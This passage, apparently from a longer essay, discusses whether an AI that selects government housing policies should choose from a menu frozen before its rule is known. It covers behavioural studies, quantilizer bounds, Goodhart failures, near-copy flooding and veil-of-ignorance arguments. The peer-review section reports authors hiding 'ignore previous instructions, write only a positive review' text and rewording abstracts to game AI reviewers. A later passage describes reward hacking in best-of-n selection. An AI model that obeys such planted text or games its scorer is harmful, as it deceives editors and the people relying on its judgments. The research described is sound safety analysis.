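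This seems to happen because of what people believe AIs value. In a later experiment, the researchers asked some participants to write down why an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotions and intuition. These participants put less emphasis on analysis than people who expected a human, with a median of 21 against 20. A government could try to correct proposers' assumptions in the same way, but any such message would hint at the criteria, and participants in this experiment overreacted to the hint. When participants were told that an AI would handle the early stages and a human would make the final decision, their answers fell between those for an AI alone and those for a human alone.

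Not telling people who or what will judge them may do little to stop them adjusting their behaviour. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had taken a recruitment company's assessment without learning who or what would evaluate them. On average, the applicants leaned towards thinking it was an algorithm. The more strongly they suspected this, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour, although the correlation was weak (0.12).

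When most proposers share a belief about the selection rule, their strategic proposals all shift in the same direction, whereas different hunches would at least keep the proposals varied. In the study with the baseline group, people who expected an AI to judge them also played down their creativity, their willingness to take risks and their attention to ethical and social considerations. A housing charity with similar ideas about AI might drop a scheme that keeps families near their relatives in favour of one whose benefits are easier to count.

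The effects in these studies were small to moderate, and most participants were taking online surveys. In a pilot on a freelancing site, 278 applicants for an event-planning job showed the same tendency, but the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment. People also sacrifice little by calling themselves analytical, while a proposer who changes a policy gives up something they want, so the same belief about AI might have a weaker effect on proposals.

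Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, tested whether people's work changes as well as their self-descriptions. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs. All knew that the captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate, and that each caption in the top 30 per cent for its photograph would earn a dollar. Some expected a human judge and the others ChatGPT. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded all the captions.

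| | Workers who expected a human | Workers who expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from the students (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

The students slightly preferred the captions that workers had written for ChatGPT, but those captions were longer, and longer captions tended to get better grades. Among captions of equal length, both the students and ChatGPT preferred the ones written for a human.

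The workers may also have misjudged the human judges. Almog and colleagues suspect that the workers expected humans to like concise captions, but another 100 characters added about one point to the grades students gave and only half a point to ChatGPT's. Proposers who guess at a selection rule can make the same kind of mistake and give up a policy they believe in for one that the selector rates no higher.

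The researchers treated pasting as a sign that workers had got outside help, including from chatbots. If proposers also rely more on chatbots when they expect an AI to choose, a menu meant to hold human proposals could be largely AI-written. That would weaken the case for restricting the AI to the menu, which depends on people having come up with the options.

### Authors who write for AI reviewers

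Some conferences and journals now use AI assessments in peer review, and others let human reviewers use language models, so academic authors often can't tell whether an AI will read their paper. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites a 2025 *Nature* report that authors had hidden instructions in their manuscripts, for example in white text on a white background. Some told an AI to ignore its previous instructions and write only a positive review.

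Hiding text in a paper resembles the safe manipulation that Holliday and Pacuit defined for voters. It may help the authors if the reviewer is an AI, and it doesn't hurt them if the reviewer is a human who doesn't notice it. Uncertainty about who will review the paper therefore does little to deter authors, unless editors look for hidden text and punish those who use it.

Authors can influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, a 2026 paper, describes an automated procedure that repeatedly rewords a paper's abstract without changing the science. The researchers tried it on 100 papers from AI conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. Among papers the AI had originally recommended rejecting, the rewording succeeded more than half the time. It also improved the AI's assessment of the papers' soundness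 and significance, which a new abstract can't have changed.

These results show that gaming an AI reviewer can benefit authors, but not how many do it. *Review Arcade* (2026) also relies on simulated authors, who keep revising their papers in response to AI reviews. Evidence of what real authors do is still mostly limited to reports like the one in *Nature*.

A freeze offers little protection against rewording, because proposers don't need to know the criteria or the weights to do it. They can test drafts on whatever AI they think most resembles the selector and submit the version it rates highest. The policy may stay the same and the proposal may still be honest in substance, but its score gives the government less information about the policy's value. Having someone restate every proposal in a standard format before the selector reads it might help.

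### People who think they are training an AI

An AI can also affect people's choices when it isn't judging them. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five experiments using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. They told some participants that their decisions would teach an AI to play.

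WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that participants who thought they were training an AI held out for a fair share more often, even when it cost them money. They continued to do so after the researchers told them the training had ended. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6. The researchers hadn't asked about motives, so participants may have wanted to teach the AI fairness or may simply have followed their instincts. Three later experiments, in *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, favour instinct, because participants rejected unfair offers even when accepting them would have earned more.

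Proposers might behave similarly if they thought the selector would learn from the list of proposals. They could submit a policy to influence the selector's later decisions, even if it had little chance of winning now. In these games people used their influence to promote fairness, but a company could try to teach the selector that its industry needs subsidies.

Telling people about an AI can also change who takes part. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, point out that people who agree to let an AI train on their data may differ systematically from those who refuse. If the organisers of a call for policies announce that an AI will choose, some organisations may decline to submit on principle. Their policies would then be missing from the list, even if everyone else submitted honest ones.

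### Whole policies from organised groups

None of these researchers asked anyone to write a policy. Their participants answered questions, ranked neighbours, described themselves, captioned photographs or divided small sums of money, and almost all acted alone. The Colombian politicians most resemble the proposers a government would have to worry about, since they had staff, local knowledge and a lot to gain. But they were changing facts about families, and researchers could use household surveys to estimate what the true scores should have looked like, whereas there is no similar record of which policy a trade association would have submitted if it hadn't known the selection rule.

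In an experiment, a government could send organisations the same call for housing policies but include the selection criteria and weights only for a randomly chosen group. If that group's policies scored better under the rule but independent experts thought them no better, the difference in scores would be a fair measure of gaming.

It's hard to predict how large that difference would be. A trade association can pay people to study a published rule and draft a dozen versions of a policy, which the caption writers had neither the time nor the money to do. A union whose members have voted for a housing policy can't easily swap it for another, so it might submit the same one whether or not it knew the rule. An organisation that wins with a policy its members dislike also has to live with the result, so it may be more restrained than a Colombian official who changed a stranger's answers.

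## How closing the menu early limits the harm a selecting AI can do

Strategic proposals do the most damage when an AI always takes the top scorer, because a single overrated proposal can mislead it. They do less damage when the AI is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of its options. The harm a quantilizer can do has a proven limit, but that limit depends on what the options are like, so it matters what the people who wrote them knew at the time.

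### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantilizer for AIs whose objective leaves out something people care about. It needs a base distribution, which gives each option a probability before anyone looks at the scores, such as how likely a human is to choose it. On a menu, the simplest choice is to give every proposal the same weight. The selector then takes four steps:

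1. Score every proposal.
2. Rank the proposals from best to worst.
3. Keep the top fraction q.
4. Pick one of those at random.

With 1,000 proposals and q = 0.1, a quantilizer keeps the best 100 and gives each a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen. If q is 1, it chooses at random from all the proposals, and as q shrinks towards zero, it comes to choose the top-scoring one. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia entry, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A menu makes a quantilizer easier to build because the AI doesn't have to learn what people might propose.

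Let D(a) be the chance of drawing proposal a from the base distribution, and Q(a) the chance that the quantilizer picks it. Throwing out everything below the top fraction q multiplies the remaining chances by at most 1/q, so for every proposal

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the hidden harm of proposal a, meaning harm that its score misses, and assume that c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over the whole menu gives

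Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden harm, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden harm of a random draw from the whole menu. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most 10 times as much hidden harm on average as a random draw. This holds even if nobody knows which proposals are harmful.

Taylor also proved that, when the harms are unknown, the quantilizer has the highest expected score of any method that meets this guarantee. If a method gave any proposal a chance above D(a)/q, all the harm might lie in that proposal, and the guarantee would fail. The method must therefore cap every proposal's chance at D(a)/q. Giving the top-scoring proposals as much chance as the caps allow, until the chances add up to 1, yields the highest expected score under those caps, and this is what a quantilizer does.

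Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee is weaker if proposals can also have hidden benefits. These can offset hidden harms across the menu, so that it looks safe on average, while the quantilizer selects proposals with the harms but not the benefits. If a hidden benefit can be worth up to b, the guaranteed value falls by a further b × (1 − q)/q, or 9b when q is 0.1. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms have a limit, only a random draw from the whole menu has any guarantee. Housing policies can easily have hidden effects of both kinds, since a new estate may revive a nearby high street or ruin it.

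Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated games with flawed scores. In one, an AI earned reward for moving a car to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill and never drove to the finish. In all three games, quantilizers did better on the true score than AIs that maximised the flawed one. But quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one game, and only with q at 0.01.

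### What strategic proposals do to the bound

In an invented example, a government receives 1,000 housing proposals, and two of them have a hidden harm of 100 each because the homes would stand on land that floods. The expected harm of a random draw is 2 × 100 / 1,000 = 0.2, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected harm of at most 0.2 / 0.1 = 2.

Now suppose the government announces in the call that the selector will rank proposals by cost per home. Land that floods is cheap, and 50 of the 1,000 proposals now contain the same hidden harm because their authors tuned them to score well. The expected harm of a random draw rises to 5, and the quantilizer's bound rises to 50. If all 50 tuned proposals reach the top 100, the quantilizer has an even chance of picking one. The theorem still holds, but the expected harm of the base distribution is 25 times higher.

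| Menu | Random draw | Quantilizer at worst (q = 0.1) | Top-score selector at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 harmful proposals | 0.2 | 2 | 100 |
| 50 harmful proposals | 5 | 50 | 100 |

The bounds understate what a freeze could achieve here. If the two harmful proposals on the frozen menu score no better than the rest, each has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the top 100, and the quantilizer's expected harm is 0.2. Announcing the rule would then raise the expected harm 250-fold, because there would be 25 times as many harmful proposals, each 10 times as likely to reach the top 100.

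A top-score selector would also have an expected harm of 0.2 on that frozen menu. But if the rule leaks to a single proposer, who then writes a harmful proposal that ranks first, the top-score selector is certain to pick it, while the quantilizer picks it 1 per cent of the time. The drawback is that the quantilizer also picks the best honest proposal only 1 per cent of the time, even if the scores are perfectly accurate.

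Changing q can't make up for announcing the rule. To bring the bound with 50 harmful proposals back down to 2, the government would need q = 2.5, but q cannot exceed 1.

A quantilizer might give proposers less reason to tune their submissions, because they only need to get into the top fraction. In a discussion of *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post by Carey, one reader compares this with paying teachers a bonus if their students' test scores pass a cutoff. Good teachers who care about real learning can pass without teaching to the test, though bad teachers will still teach to it. The reply is that nothing guarantees a limit on how far the teachers exploit the test. A menu's cutoff also moves, so if enough rivals tune their proposals, an honest proposer drops out of the top tenth and has to tune as well.

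The bound also covers only a single decision, and MIRI notes that quantilizers can behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose one year's policy relaxes building inspections and the next year's pays builders for every home they finish. Each might be harmless alone, but two separate choices with q = 0.1 can make a dangerous pair up to 100 times as likely as two random draws would.

### Errors that remain when nobody games the score

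Closing the menu early prevents only some of the kinds of failure that Goodhart's law covers. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types: adversarial, regressional, extremal and causal.

Closing the menu early is meant to limit adversarial failures, in which someone with different goals exploits the measure. In one version, people see which measure a regulator will use and then decide what to optimise. Closing the menu first reverses that order. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends much the same thing, which he calls post-hoc specification. He would leave only part of the measure, such as the weights, undecided until people have acted. People then have less reason to game any one component, since it may count for little.

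Regressional failures come from noise. If a score is the true value plus random error, the top scorer is probably both good and lucky. Suppose that value and error vary equally widely and both follow a bell curve. A proposal that scores 20 points above average can then be expected to be only 10 points better than average, though the top scorer still has the highest expected value. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest to handle, because one can discount high scores in advance.

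Extremal failures are more dangerous. A score may track value well among ordinary proposals but not among unusual ones. For example, large projects tend to cost less per home, but a project ten times larger than any yet built might need its own reservoir. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the severity of the problem depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. The problem is mild when errors follow a bell curve. If huge errors are more common than hugely valuable options, the relationship can reverse among the top scorers, with higher scores tending to mean worse options.

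In causal failures, acting on a measure changes its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who builds so many windmills in a windy area that they slow the wind. Similarly, a housing policy that looks cheap at today's land prices may push those prices up.

Language models provide evidence that selection can go wrong even without gaming. In a method called best-of-n, a model generates n answers and a scorer picks the one it rates highest. The model doesn't adapt its answers to the scorer, which makes the pool somewhat like a frozen menu. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy on a set of school maths problems first rose and then fell as n increased. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a related problem in robot control, where larger pools led the scorer to favour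 actions it had rated too highly.

Larger menus are riskier partly because they are more likely to contain a rare option that the scorer badly overrates. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that this likelihood depends on how rare such options are and how many options there are in total. If one honest proposal in 500 is overrated this badly, a menu of 100 has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a menu of 1,000 has an 86 per cent chance.

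Choosing less sharply can help with these errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Taking the top-scoring output yields a quality of 0.4, worse than the average of 0.74 from a random draw. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks the third output a fifth of the time and the first output otherwise, for an average of 0.80. With q = 0.5, the average is 0.88.

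The gains may be smaller in practice. The robot study tried a method that gives high scorers better odds without always choosing the top one. The method helped only modestly, and no single setting worked best for every kind of error. *From Curiosity to Caution* got better results on the maths problems by subtracting points from answers whose scores were uncertain, so accuracy kept rising with n. For policies, this penalty would also lower the scores of good ideas that nobody has tried.

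### Honest proposals that do harm

The motive behind a proposal does not affect the bound. If 50 proposers sincerely recommend a cheap cladding without realising that it burns, the expected harm of a random draw is again 5 and the bound is again 50. If the selector rewards low cost, these proposals will rank higher, just as if the proposers had tuned them, and a freeze does not prevent this.

The quantilizer also limits expected harm only relative to a random draw from the menu. If one proposal in 1,000 hides a harm of 100,000, a random draw has an expected harm of 100 and the bound is 1,000. A government that freezes the menu would therefore still need experts to look for dangerous proposals before the selector chooses. If they removed 40 of the 50 cladding proposals, the bound would fall from 50 to about 10. They would probably catch fewer of the strategic proposals, whose authors have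 a reason to hide the flaw.

### Flooding the menu with near-copies

A group can also exploit a quantilizer by submitting many near-copies of a high-scoring policy. If it adds 100 copies to a menu of 1,000 policies, the top tenth grows to 110 places. If the copies fill 100 of those places, the group has a 91 per cent chance of winning.

A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers*, an online introduction, raises a similar worry, that a highly capable AI could generate thousands of trivial variations of one dangerous action. The reply is that a quantilizer samples from a model of what trusted humans would do, so the AI can't pad the list. But proposers write the menu, and some of them may want to pad it.

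Proposers can submit many versions of a proposal without knowing the selection rule. Not knowing it even gives them another reason to do so, because they can tune one version to each rule they consider plausible. This tactic also works against a selector that picks the highest-scoring proposal. A freeze therefore needs a limit on submissions per proposer, though a determined group could get around the limit by setting up front organisations.

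Another defence is to make similar proposals share their weight. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) presents a way to do this for news feeds. The method links posts that are within a certain distance of each other. Posts with exactly the same links form a group, and each group gets an equal weight to divide among its members. The method repeats this for a range of distances and averages the results. In a small simulation, an attacker added 20 variants of one post to a feed of 26. With equal weights per post, the campaign took up nearly half the feed, but the method cut its share to about that of a few independent posts. If a government counted the 100 near-copies on its menu as one policy, the group's chance of winning would fall from 91 per cent to about 1 per cent.

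The method also reduced the weight of six similar posts from independent users, because it can't distinguish real agreement from a campaign. This matters less on a menu than in a news feed, since a selector needs to see each option only once. Deciding what counts as a copy is harder. Two proposals might differ only in the site they name, but one of the sites might flood.

Copies can also distort the result if the selector compares proposals with each other instead of scoring them separately. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which three groups of people compare options a, b and c, and a wins the largest average share of its comparisons. But b beats c 64 per cent of the time, while a beats c only 45 per cent, so adding an exact copy of c puts b in the lead. Supporters of b could gain by submitting copies of a policy they don't want.

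Voting theorists call a method independent of clones if adding a copy of one candidate can't change the result in this way. Few methods pass this test. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) proves that, with four or more candidates, three methods that do pass are not reliably independent of near-copies. In data from Scottish local elections, figure skating and small deliberating juries, however, the closer two candidates were to being exact clones, the less likely removing one was to change the winner.

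### Menus that are too small or too uniform

A call for policies might attract only ten proposals. The top tenth is then a single proposal, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always picks the highest-scoring one. If one of the ten has a hidden harm of 100 and the others have none, the expected harm of a random draw is 10 and the bound is 100. That is the full harm of the bad proposal, so the bound gives no protection. The government could raise q to 0.5 and draw from the best five, but it would then enact the fifth-best proposal one time in five.

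If the proposals all score about the same, favouring the top scorers adds risk for almost no gain, so Carey's post recommends drawing at random from the whole distribution instead. A menu could become this uniform if most proposers made the same guess about what an AI would choose. It could also be small if organisations were reluctant to pay for a detailed proposal without knowing the selection criteria.

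If every proposal on the menu is poor, no selection method can produce a good policy, and nobody can add a better proposal after the freeze. The government could include its current policy on the menu and instruct the selector to keep it unless another proposal reaches a minimum score. That would avoid enacting a bad policy, but the housing shortage would continue until the next call for proposals.

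## The veil-of-ignorance argument for closing the menu first

A quantilizer's guarantee is worth little unless most of the menu is harmless to begin with. The main argument that a freeze will improve the menu has three premises:

1. People who know the selection rule fit their proposals to it.
2. People who don't know the rule can't fit their proposals to it.
3. People who can't fit their proposals to the rule submit the policy they judge best.

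Knowing the rule changes what many people submit, as the evidence from Colombia and Amravati showed. The more proposers who would submit the same policy whether or not they knew the rule, the less a government gains by withholding it.

Not knowing the rule makes it harder for people to tailor their proposals to it, though they can still act on a guess. This supports a more modest version of the argument, which doesn't claim that tailoring is impossible.

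The weakest premise is that people who can't tailor their proposals will submit the policy they judge best. If "best" means best for the proposer, the premise follows almost directly from the definition of an honest proposal, although some proposers may hedge with a compromise or not bother to submit anything. If it means best for the public, the premise is about motives, and it isn't obvious why ignorance of a selection rule would improve those. However, several philosophers and economists have argued that a different kind of ignorance can make selfish people choose as if they were impartial.

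### How ignorance can make selfish people impartial

The economist John Harsanyi published an early version of the idea in 1953, in a paper he wrote as a student in Sydney. As the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles* explains, his impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's preferences and circumstances. If a policy gives person i a utility of Uᵢ, and there are n people, the observer's expected utility is

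(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n.

The observer therefore prefers the policy with the highest average utility, even if they care only about themselves.

The philosopher John Rawls imagined people in an "original position", choosing principles of justice for their society from behind a veil of ignorance. According to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, a review of research on deliberate ignorance, they don't know their own or anyone else's social status, race, gender, assets, abilities, education or psychological dispositions. They also don't know the odds of each outcome. Rawls argued that they would follow the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad.

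The two approaches can favour different policies. The table gives invented utilities for three groups of equal size.

| Policy | Landlords | Homeowners | Tenants | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for landlords | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Grants for home extensions | 6 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Social housing | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Landlords who know their position choose the subsidy, which mainly benefits them. Harsanyi's observer chooses the extension grants, and the people in Rawls's original position choose social housing. The observer and the people in the original position disagree about what is fair, but none of them chooses the subsidy.

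James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock brought the idea closer to real politics in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), where people know who they are and look after their own interests. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, each person decides which activities the government should run by comparing the costs they expect under private and collective organisation. But constitutional rules last a long time, and people can't predict which side of later disputes they will be on. An essay on Econlib quotes Buchanan and Tullock's conclusion that someone this uncertain has nothing to gain from rules that favour a particular region, class or group.

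These theories are about choosing a society's basic rules. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, asked whether a constitution can put officials under similar uncertainty when they make ordinary decisions. He defines a veil rule as one that suppresses self-interest by making decision-makers uncertain who will gain and who will lose. They may not know who they are, as in Rawls's thought experiment, or they may know but be unsure whether they or others will gain more.

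Real laws mostly take the latter approach, since officials usually know their own interests. For example, an official who regulates the stock market may have to put their assets in a blind trust, so they can't tell whether a decision will make them richer. Vermeule points out that such rules only have to prevent decisions that every plausible idea of fairness condemns, such as officials raising their own pay. The rules therefore don't require anyone to settle the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls.

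### A subsidy for the proposer's own industry

A freeze doesn't create either kind of uncertainty. Proposers know who they are and who would gain from each policy they might write. They don't know which proposal will win, but that gives them no reason to be less selfish.

Suppose an association of house builders is choosing which of two proposals to submit. A subsidy for its members would be worth 100 to them, and a reform of planning permission would be worth 30. If the association knows nothing about the selection rule and assumes both proposals are equally likely to win, it submits the subsidy.

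As with the developer who dropped the farmland scheme, announcing the rule could lead the association to make a less selfish proposal. If the government says the selector favours policies that produce the most homes per pound of public money, the association might give the subsidy a 0.5 per cent chance of being chosen and the reform a 4 per cent chance. Submitting the subsidy is then worth 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 and submitting the reform 30 × 0.04 = 1.2, so it submits the reform. The subsidy is the honest proposal here and the reform is the strategic one. A freeze could therefore get an honest proposal from everyone and still fill the menu with requests for money.

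Selfish proposals might be easier to recognise if the menu closes before anyone knows the selection criteria, because their backers would have to guess what to disguise. Home builders who knew the criteria could design a subsidy that scores well on each of them. Even without that knowledge, though, most would probably guess that handouts would score badly and present the subsidy as help for first-time buyers.

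Another argument for keeping proposers uninformed doesn't require them to become impartial. Fitts (1990), in *Can Ignorance Be Bliss?*, discusses the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police offer each of two suspects a shorter sentence for informing on the other. They do worse if both accept than if both refuse. The usual solution is for them to agree in advance to refuse, but Fitts points out that they would also do better if they never heard the offer.

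Competing proposers can face the same dilemma. Suppose two charities each value winning with their favourite policy at 10, winning with a tailored one at 9, and losing at 0. If neither tailors its policy, each has an even chance of winning and expects 5. If only one does, it is sure to win and gets 9. Each charity therefore does better by tailoring, whatever the other does, but if both tailor, each expects only 4.5. Both would be better off if neither knew the rule. The public would also benefit if it preferred the charities' favourite policies to the tailored ones, but it might not if the competitors were two builders' associations asking for subsidies.

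### What people choose behind a real veil

Experiments suggest that people choose differently when they don't know their own position. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of a tree-harvesting task, with 2,508 participants recruited online. Each participant worked in a group of four with help from an AI. The other three members were bots, but in four of the studies the researchers told participants that the bots were people. Some members had fields with many trees and others had fields with few, and participants expected a larger bonus for a larger harvest.

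Participants chose whether the AI would follow the principle of helping the members with the poorest fields or that of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the richest fields. In half the conditions, people chose behind a veil of ignorance, before learning which field they had. In the rest, they chose after learning it.

The table shows how the veil changed the odds of choosing to help the worst-off. The odds are the probability of making a choice divided by the probability of not making it, so an odds ratio of 2.6 would raise a 50 per cent probability to about 72 per cent. The last column gives the change in the odds of keeping the original choice among people who would gain by switching principles after the researchers assigned them to a new field.

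| Study | Helping the worst-off | Keeping the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic task | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2. Larger repeat | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3. Live video game | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4. Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | No clear difference |
| 5. Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The estimate of 9.3 comes from a small study and is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6. The larger studies give a better idea of the effect.

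Choosing behind the veil made people more likely to keep their principle only if that principle was helping the worst-off. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen it behind the veil kept it when switching would have benefited them, compared with 30 per cent of those who had chosen it knowing their field. Among people who had chosen the largest total harvest, 29 per cent of those behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 33 per cent of those who knew their field.

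Fairness seems to explain these choices better than fear of ending up with a poor field. In the first study, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. But participants explained their choices after making them, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

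These results support rules that hide who will gain, and a freeze doesn't hide that. Proposers under a freeze are more like the participants who already knew their fields. The proposers also have far more at stake than participants playing for a bonus of at most £1.50, and they write their own policies instead of choosing between two principles.

In the fifth study, the veil had no clear effect on choices when participants saw only charts and the labels "A" and "B". Weidinger and colleagues suspect that people reason less about morality when nobody describes the principles in words. A government calling for policies could therefore ask proposers to state plainly who would gain from their policy and who would lose. This might make proposals fairer, but the studies didn't test it because nobody in them wrote a policy.

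The evidence from constitution-making is less encouraging. At the 1787 convention that drafted the US Constitution, George Mason argued that the rich should protect the rights of the poor because their own descendants would end up among them. Gouverneur Morris asked how anyone could know which state they or their children would live in a year later. Yet on many issues, according to Vermeule, delegates from large and small states pursued their short-term interests and settled the major choices partly by bargaining. He cites Robert McGuire's finding that delegates' votes correlated with the economic interests of their constituents and, less strongly, with their own.

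The volume of national case studies that includes *Is the Swiss Constitution Really Constitutional?* (2015) offers a more favourable assessment. The economist Roger Congleton writes that its contributors generally found considerable uncertainty when people negotiated constitutions. However, the project inferred this uncertainty from the wording of the constitutions, on the theory that uncertain drafters write more about political authority than about wealth or knowledge. The result is therefore weak evidence for the theory itself, and uncertain drafters may still have been partial.

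The blog post *Magna Carta Club* argues that most constitutional rules lock in existing political advantages, and proposes reading Magna Carta to see whether this view or Buchanan's better predicts its contents. Even if Buchanan is right about constitutions, his argument depends on rules lasting for generations. A housing subsidy can pay out within a year or two, when builders still know what they stand to gain.

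### Making proposers unsure who will gain

A government could add the missing uncertainty by restricting what people may propose, for example by requiring general rules. The US Constitution forbids legislatures to punish named people without a trial, and some state constitutions forbid laws that give special benefits to particular people, groups or places. A call for housing policies could similarly bar proposals that name a firm or a site.

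General wording isn't enough if proposers already know who qualifies. A subsidy for one named builder identifies who will benefit. A subsidy for every builder that has completed 100 flats since 2020 names nobody, but builders can still look up whether they qualify. Only a subsidy for every builder that completes 100 flats from now on leaves individual firms unsure whether they will benefit. Vermeule makes the same point with three imaginary laws against theft, and concludes that generality and a focus on future conduct each help create this uncertainty.

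Neither requirement would stop the builders' association, because "all house builders" is a general category that includes the association's members. A stricter test would reject any policy that benefits a closed class, meaning one that nobody can later join or leave. But this would also rule out rehousing the current tenants of a single flooded estate. American courts have faced a similar problem with laws that impose burdens, because a ban on closed classes would rule out some harmless rules, such as requiring people with epilepsy to get a licence to operate dangerous machinery.

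Another option is to delay the benefits. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next election of representatives. A representative with a 40 per cent chance of re-election can therefore expect only $4,000 from a $10,000 rise. Similarly, a builder that might go bankrupt could not count on a housing subsidy that started five years after selection. The association could count on it more, because it expects to represent whoever is building homes by then. The delay would also postpone help for people who need homes now.

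Making policies hard to repeal would probably do less, because proposers can ignore the distant future. Suppose a subsidy pays builders 10 a year for five years, and then the taxes that fund it cost them 10 a year for ever. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the gains are worth about 43 today and the losses about 157, so the builders wouldn't propose it. At 20 per cent, the gains are worth about 30 and the losses about 20, so they would. Vermeule adds that it may be rational for people who can't predict the long-term effects at all to ignore them and take the short-term gain.

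Drawing lots would create uncertainty more directly. A council that proposes a grant for its own town is sure to benefit if its proposal is chosen. If the government allowed it to propose only a grant for one of ten similar towns, including its own, and then drew lots to decide which, a winning proposal would have a one in ten chance of benefiting the council. One drawback is that the grant may go to a town that needs it less. Vermeule notes that American law uses lotteries to choose jury pools and panels of judges, but the Constitution hardly uses them.

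It may be simpler to stop proposers from benefiting. Vermeule calls this a conflict-of-interest rule, because it makes people certain that they won't gain, whereas a veil rule leaves them unsure whether they will. The French assembly that drafted the constitution of 1791 did this when its members made themselves ineligible for the first legislature under it. A government could make proposers and their members ineligible for money from the winning policy. That would prevent the builders' subsidy, but it would also stop a tenants' union from proposing repairs to its members' homes.

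### What a freeze costs in information and motivation

Veil rules can deprive people of information they need to make good decisions. Vermeule gives the example of delaying all legislation by ten years, which would leave a country living under laws written by people who knew nothing of the previous decade. A freeze causes a smaller loss of information, because selection criteria often show what is needed. If proposers see that the criteria penalise heavy water use, they can tell that water is scarce and avoid designing an estate too large for the local supply. The government could reduce this loss by publishing the facts about water in the call for proposals while withholding how much weight they will carry in the selection.

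A freeze still lets proposers use what they know about their own lives. Critics of Rawls object that his veil abstracts too much from real life, and the textbook chapter *Justice* partly agrees, though it adds that considering other points of view can correct people's biases. A tenants' group that has spent years dealing with damp flats knows things about housing that officials don't, and its proposal would lose much of its value if the group had to write it without knowing its own circumstances.

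The other drawback of veil rules is that they reduce motivation. The framers of the US Constitution thought people acted mainly out of self-interest, so a rule that weakens self-interest also leads people to do less. Vermeule uses this to explain why the Constitution imposes veil rules mainly on Congress. The framers worried that Congress would legislate too much and that presidents would do too little, so they were more willing to accept some self-interest in presidents.

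Under a freeze, people may put less work into proposals because they can't tell what is wanted. Suppose a proposal costs a charity £5,000 to write. If the charity reads the criteria, sees that its idea fits them and estimates a 10 per cent chance of winning, the proposal is worth writing if it values winning at £50,000 or more. If it can't see the criteria and estimates a 2 per cent chance, it has to value winning at £250,000 or more.

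Builders who expect a subsidy to bring them £50 million would propose it whether or not they knew how the AI would choose, since even a 2 per cent chance is worth £1 million to them. Proposers with less to gain will be more likely to drop out, so the menu may contain a larger share of self-interested proposals. Vermeule expects veil rules to reduce self-interested decisions, but a freeze leaves the self-interest in place and could have the opposite effect. A freeze may also attract some people who would have given up after reading the criteria, so the total number of proposals needn't fall.

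The proposals that do arrive may be weaker. A charity might pay £2,000 for an energy survey if it knew that the selector scored energy use. If it thought the chance of this was only one in five, the survey would add a fifth as much to the proposal's expected score, and the charity might not pay for it. The selector would then have less evidence if energy use did count.

The government could offset some of this by paying a flat fee for every complete proposal, which would help charities with small budgets without revealing the rule. The fee would also attract people who only want the money, so the government would have to set a minimum standard, and the limit on submissions per proposer would matter even more. If a call would otherwise attract thousands of submissions, the government might prefer to pay nothing and accept a smaller menu.

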